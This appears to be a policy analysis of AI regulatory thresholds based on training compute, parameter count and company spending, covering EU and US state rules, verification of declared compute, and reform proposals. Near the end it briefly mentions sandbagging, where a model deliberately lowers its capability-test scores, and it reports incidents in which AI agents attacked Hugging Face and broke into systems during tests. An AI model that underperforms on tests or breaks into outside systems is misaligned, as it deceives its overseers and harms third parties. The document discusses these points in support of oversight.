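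The public doesn't know the compute figure in Europe or America, but for different reasons. In Europe, an authority has the figure or can demand it, but confidentiality rules prevent officials from passing it on. The EU could tell the public more by changing what the Commission may publish, without asking developers for anything new. In America, the state offices never receive the figure because the law doesn't require developers to report it, so they would have nothing to publish even without confidentiality rules. New York and Illinois could require the figure through their forms, but California would apparently need new legislation.

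The company normally doesn't have to record the total parameter count until it releases the model, and the AI Office then has to ask for it. From January to September, probably no official anywhere would know that the model had ten trillion parameters unless the company chose to tell them.

If ByteDance trained the same model in China and offered it only there, the Commission and the American states would receive no notice, and the Chinese regulator would have to wait for the launch application, perhaps in August. If ByteDance used the model only for research, no rule in any of these places would clearly require it to tell anyone.

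### Checking a declared figure

The AI Office can run a first check from the EU's documentation form alone, because the form includes both compute and chip-days. In the imagined run, pre-training takes about 983,000 chip-days. Dividing 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by that time gives 1.06 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. That is about 42% of the chip's 16-bit peak, a plausible rate, if the peak is the same as the GB200's. If the company had declared a tenth of the compute with the same chip-days, its chips would have run at 4% of their peak, and the Office would have good reason to ask why.

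The same chip-days give only a rough estimate of the compute, though. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* reports tests in which each chip performed 1,258 trillion operations a second on sequences of 8,000 tokens but only 883 trillion on sequences of a million. At those two speeds, 983,000 chip-days correspond to 1.07 × 10²⁶ and 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which are on opposite sides of the American threshold. Nvidia's new software was also between 5% and 55% faster than an older method, depending on the setup. To narrow the estimate, a regulator would need the sequence lengths and the speed that the training software recorded.

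A dishonest developer could understate compute and chip-days together, so the regulator also needs records that the developer doesn't write. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider's invoices show how many it used and for how long. If the company has its own data centre, purchase records and the logs of the program that assigns jobs to chips can provide the same information, but the company keeps those logs itself. Article 91 seems to let the Commission demand documents only from the model's developer, so the Commission might have to get even the cloud invoices from the developer.

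Electricity use is harder to hide, but it wouldn't prove that a company had under-declared its compute. If each chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the imagined cluster needs about 25 megawatts and uses 47 gigawatt-hours over 80 days of pre-training. A company that had declared a tenth of the compute would have to explain where the other nine-tenths of the electricity went. It could say that the chips were serving customers or running experiments, and meter readings couldn't disprove that. At a site the size of Colossus 2, the cluster of 12,288 chips would be about 2% of the load, which other work on the site could easily account for.

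Auditors with access to the company's systems can do much better. They can confirm the total parameter count from the stored weights, but the weights don't show how long the company trained them. To check that, auditors could repeat the training between two neighbouring checkpoints on the same data and see whether the result matches the later checkpoint. Repeating 1% of a $100 million run would cost about $1 million in compute.

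Illinois is the only state with a law that could give auditors this kind of access, starting in 2028, and it's doubtful that rerunning part of the training would count as reasonably necessary. California's Department of Technology might also encourage outside verification, because when it reviews the definitions in SB 53, it has to favour ones that outsiders can verify. It also has to favour ones that a developer can apply before training begins. A compute threshold is easy to apply in advance, because the developer plans the compute before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

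All of these checks begin with a declared figure. If a company declares nothing, satellite images may show that it has a large data centre, but a regulator would need an insider's report or an unusually good guess to identify a ten-trillion-parameter training run there.

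## Arguments for thresholds on compute, parameters or companies

The EU, three American states and South Korea use training compute to decide which models or developers their strictest AI rules cover. Critics have proposed other criteria, such as the developer's spending or the results of capability tests. Laws could also set a threshold on parameters, but existing ones give parameter count at most a minor role.

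### Four premises for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), is an early and detailed defence of compute thresholds. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and to base decisions about safety measures on tests of the model itself. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment.

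The main premises of the arguments for thresholds are that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, that developers know before training how much compute they will use, that they can't easily understate it, and that a high threshold exempts small developers.

#### Compute tracks capability

More training compute lowers a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to mean greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. People also rely on it more, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

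*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds are too crude for their current use. None of the policies that set one justifies the number. Some known harms, such as toxic output and leaks of memorized private data, grow with scale, but they already appear in models trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Hooker also points to small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

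These examples compare parameter counts, so they are stronger evidence against parameter thresholds than against compute thresholds. A dense model with 4.5% of the parameters uses as much training compute if its developer trains it on 22 times as many tokens.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, replies to critics of compute thresholds that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That is no longer a safe generalization, because GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, as analysts at Epoch AI argued.

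Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls them the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵ after between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Heim and Koessler answer that this progress is gradual and field-wide, so a regulator can follow it by lowering the threshold. But they admit that lowering it would bring in more small developers, which is an argument for raising it instead.

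Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes a different objection. A model can often do better if it spends more compute on each answer, for instance by reasoning for longer, and training thresholds don't count that compute. Ord suggests a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of added compute per answer

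By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much compute per answer performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, trained with about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would need about 45 times as much compute per answer to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that answers directly.

The rule is rough, as Ord notes that many methods reach a point where extra compute stops helping, and that the gains are largest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked. Ord was writing after reports that larger pre-training runs had brought only modest gains, but developers have since returned to building larger models. The objection still holds for a model just below a threshold if a user spends heavily to run it on a few important tasks.

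This argument is weaker if developers use the extra compute during training. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute a reasoning model uses to generate private training data for its successor. Counting the compute users consume would be much harder, because whether a model was covered would depend on how each customer used it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but thinks this would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut.

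#### Developers know it before training

Large training runs cost so much that companies plan them carefully and can estimate the compute before they start. A regulator can therefore require security measures while the weights are still being trained, which it couldn't do if it relied on a test of the finished model.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports estimates that post-training already accounted for 10 to 20% of total compute and was expected to grow. The European Commission and the American states count post-training. Counting it is the better choice now, but it makes the advance estimate less certain, since a developer can keep adding reinforcement learning as long as the results improve.

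Regulators also can't predict a model's capabilities from the estimate as reliably as before. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that they could use the scaling laws for pre-training to predict roughly how capable a planned model would be. Post-training has no equally well-tested scaling law.

#### It is hard to understate

A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold normally gets a weaker model, which discourages evasion. Cloud companies can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes compute as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify.

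Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree about the definition. They ask whether failed runs and synthetic data should count, which the EU's guidelines have since answered in part. Two of their harder cases remain open. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, its training never ends, and all the compute used to run it might have to count. And if a covered model discovers a more efficient architecture, a developer could use that architecture to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Legislators would then have to decide whether the successor is covered because its predecessor was. States could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one and exempt in another.

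A developer can also get around a limit by splitting up the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this problem for caps on the size of chip clusters. A developer could divide a run into many small tasks on separate clusters, and inspectors would have trouble noticing unless they could link the records. A compute threshold has the same problem if each data centre reports only its own share.

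#### It spares small developers

Heim and Koessler put the cost of the final pre-training run at about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations and $7 million for 10²⁵, at 2024 prices. The compute a dollar buys has been doubling about every 2.1 years, so on that trend the 10²⁶ run cost around $35 million by mid-2026. The premise weakens every year the threshold stays the same. The American states partly make up for this by reserving the heavier duties for developers with high revenue.

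LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that even without a formal threshold, courts and regulators could use compute under existing law as a sign of how much risk a system poses.

### A threshold on parameters

A parameter threshold would be simpler to apply than a compute threshold. The developer fixes the number of parameters before training, when it designs the model, and nobody needs rules on how to count failed runs or synthetic data. An auditor with access to the weights can count the parameters without reconstructing months of training. Outsiders can also partly test a developer's claim by asking the model questions like Li's about obscure facts, although these can't reliably distinguish five trillion parameters from ten.

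A parameter threshold would also cover some large models that compute thresholds miss, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose estimated training compute is just below the EU's threshold. It is less clear whether a regulator should cover such a model because of its size. In Microsoft's tests, adding experts to a model helped most with general knowledge. That could matter for misuse that depends on specialist facts, but probably matters less for hacking.

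Heim and Koessler rated parameters and other possible metrics in what they call a first-pass ranking. The ratings are their judgement and not measurements:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
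| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |

"Effective compute" is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It would solve the efficiency problem, but Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now because researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

Parameter count is a weaker indicator of risk, mainly because it ignores training data. Two models with ten trillion parameters can differ more than 1,300-fold in training compute. Sparse designs and lookup tables also inflate the count without adding compute per token.

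Developers could also easily redesign a model to avoid a parameter threshold. Judging by Microsoft's tests with 256 and 1,024 experts, a developer could cut a model's total parameters by almost three-quarters and make up the loss with about a third more training compute. If that held for larger models, a company planning ten trillion parameters could get under a threshold of three trillion without losing capability. It could also let several layers share parameters, or remove the parameters that contribute least after training. Cutting training compute by three-quarters would reduce capability far more than cutting parameters by the same share. This ease of avoidance is probably the strongest reason not to use parameters as the main trigger.

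#### Size as a second reported figure

A parameter count can still be useful to a regulator that already has the compute figure. Developers now depart so widely from the Chinchilla ratio, and use such sparse designs, that the regulator can't work out a model's size from compute alone. Heim and Koessler reasonably thought in 2024 that the count would add little, because developers who divide their compute optimally between parameters and data end up with a predictable size for a given architecture.

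A model's total parameter count affects who could use a stolen copy, because larger models need more memory, and how quickly a thief could take one. At 8 bits per parameter, a ten-trillion-parameter model is a 10-terabyte file, which takes about 22 hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An authority that sets security standards for model weights therefore has a good reason to want to know the total parameter count.

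The active parameter count is more useful than the total for checking the declared compute with the 6ND rule, so a regulator should ask for both. Since the parameter count wouldn't decide who is covered, developers would have little reason to distort their designs to keep it low.

### A threshold on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates many banks and insurers. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say the exact amount is open to debate, and that the rule could use spending on compute instead of all research and development. (Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy.)

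Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for company thresholds partly from the history of reasoning models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. A Microsoft paper put o1 at about 300 billion parameters and o1-mini at about 100 billion, though it may have published these figures by accident and they may be wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company threshold would still have covered OpenAI's work on it.

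Some dangers also don't depend on the properties of a single model. A company might fail to protect an important algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models that together are more dangerous than one large model. Rules for companies can address all these dangers without requiring officials to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

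The companies with reported or announced models of around ten trillion parameters would almost certainly exceed $1 billion a year, so the rule would cover their largest runs no matter how sparse the models were or how few tokens the runs used. For an authority to learn of those runs, the law would also have to require covered companies to report them.

The main objection is that companies other than the biggest spenders may also come to build dangerous models. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $84 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so a company could in principle pass the American compute threshold while spending less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would also cost far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would be insufficient if smaller developers could build models capable of helping with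 biological weapons, and say they have no very good answer to that. They are less worried that companies will split themselves up to stay below the limit, because banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and there are so few leading developers that a split would be obvious.

A revenue threshold is easier to check because companies already keep audited accounts, but it misses a well-funded developer with few customers. A threshold on AI research spending is closer to what matters, but someone has to decide which costs count, and that could become as complicated as deciding which compute counts.

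Some proposals would create an institution organized around companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI. In the version it describes, frontier developers would have to join, and the rules would have the force of law, subject to appeal to a supervising agency and the courts. Critics mainly worry that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development.

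### Capability tests and combined triggers

Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger than training compute or parameter count is. A test can show that a small model is able to break into well-protected computers, however little compute was used to train it. Better algorithms don't make a threshold based on such tests obsolete. The United States already plans to use this approach for cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409, with classified benchmarks.

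Capabilities are hard to test. A test can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one, because small changes in wording can change the answers considerably. Developers can choose favourable tests, and a developer or the model itself might deliberately lower the model's score, which researchers call sandbagging. Nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous test results brought a company under regulation, it would have an incentive not to look for them, and that the public depends heavily on these companies to do so.

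For these reasons, many researchers prefer to combine triggers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that thresholds on compute, capability and risk have different functions and can't replace one another. Compute is suitable for deciding which models to examine, but not for deciding whether a developer may go ahead. Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to find the most capable models, and user numbers to find the most widely used. The EU already imposes extra duties on online platforms that reach 45 million monthly users in the Union.

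The American states impose their heavier duties only on developers with both high compute and high revenue. A rule that covered developers with either would leave fewer gaps but include more companies that pose little risk. Each added condition also gives developers and regulators another definition to argue about.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see promise in a simpler combination, in which a whole company comes under the rules if it trains one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a law could also cover the company's smaller models and its security. They regard this as a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the problems of measuring compute.

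### How quickly thresholds age

A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in total:

| By | Low scenario | Median | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest training run in each year from investment, chip prices and training time. In the median scenario, that compute grows 4.6-fold a year. Epoch AI then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010. Before about 2028, the result depends heavily on how many developers stay close to the leader. After that, even average notable models are trained with around 10²⁶ FLOP, so the total number of models matters more.

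*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts slightly slower growth. It projects 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, with the number added each year continuing to rise.

It is hard to tell whether the projections are on track. Epoch AI named xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model it estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, and there seems to be no more recent published count. The total also depends on the counting rules. Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained successors once, so if Grok 4 was a further-trained version of Grok 3, they count as one model.

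The largest open-weight models are probably below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than five times what Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. If close to 30 models are above the threshold, most must be closed models, whose training compute outsiders can only estimate. An authority that received compute figures could easily determine how many models are above the threshold, but the American states don't collect those figures.

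The growing number of models is a bigger problem for the EU, which requires a notice for each model above the threshold, than for states that list companies. A company that trains ten covered models still appears once on New York's list. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States.

Regulators could also set a threshold that moves automatically. Hooker proposes tying it to a percentile of the models released each year and combining compute with several measures of performance in a risk index. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far. If the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 is right and no larger run has followed, that threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable, but developers couldn't be sure in advance whether they were covered, because that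 would depend on other companies' unpublished figures. It would also exempt models just because someone had built a larger one, even if the exempted models were still dangerous.

### Proposals to change the thresholds

The EU's threshold is under the most pressure to change. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption of risk. The Commission can itself change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, and planned to brief member states in September 2025.

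It has moved slowly since then. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk was put off. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold apparently remained at 10²⁵ FLOP in early December.

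Raising the EU's notification threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would bring it into line with the American states and South Korea, but it could also remove the only advance notice that any government receives of many very large training runs. The developer of a ten-trillion-parameter model that takes 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train now has to notify the Commission if it plans to sell the model in Europe. Under the higher threshold it would not have to, unless the Commission kept a separate notice requirement at the old level.

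The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of its definitions, while the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold on its own. It wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and changes as models do. This would prevent state definitions from diverging, but it would depend on capability tests that are still unreliable.

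### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about how well compute predicts danger today. If the largest training runs still produce the most dangerous models, a regulator can keep a compute threshold and adjust it from time to time. If post-training and long reasoning matter as much as the size of the training run, the threshold will exempt some models that ought to be examined, and the case for regulating companies is stronger.

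Public evidence can't establish how closely training compute is related to dangerous capabilities, because developers rarely publish both the training compute and the dangerous-capability test results for the same model. The European Commission can obtain both from developers, so it could check the relationship before deciding on a new threshold.

People also disagree about when oversight should begin. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Anthropic's models all happened during tests, which suggests that oversight should begin before a model is released. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, cites incidents of this kind in arguing that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate such risks. It points to the securities industry's self-regulatory body as a possible example. Oversight during training has to rely on something known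 by then, such as planned compute, the parameter count or the company's spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, when they may not yet be settled. A notice at that stage gives officials a plan and a few numbers, but no finding that the model is dangerous. If oversight can wait until release, capability tests and user numbers can serve as triggers, and compute loses its main advantage.

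Ball and Ramakrishnan's own suggestion falls between these positions. A covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or offering to customers. That would include a ten-trillion-parameter model still in training, however much compute it used.
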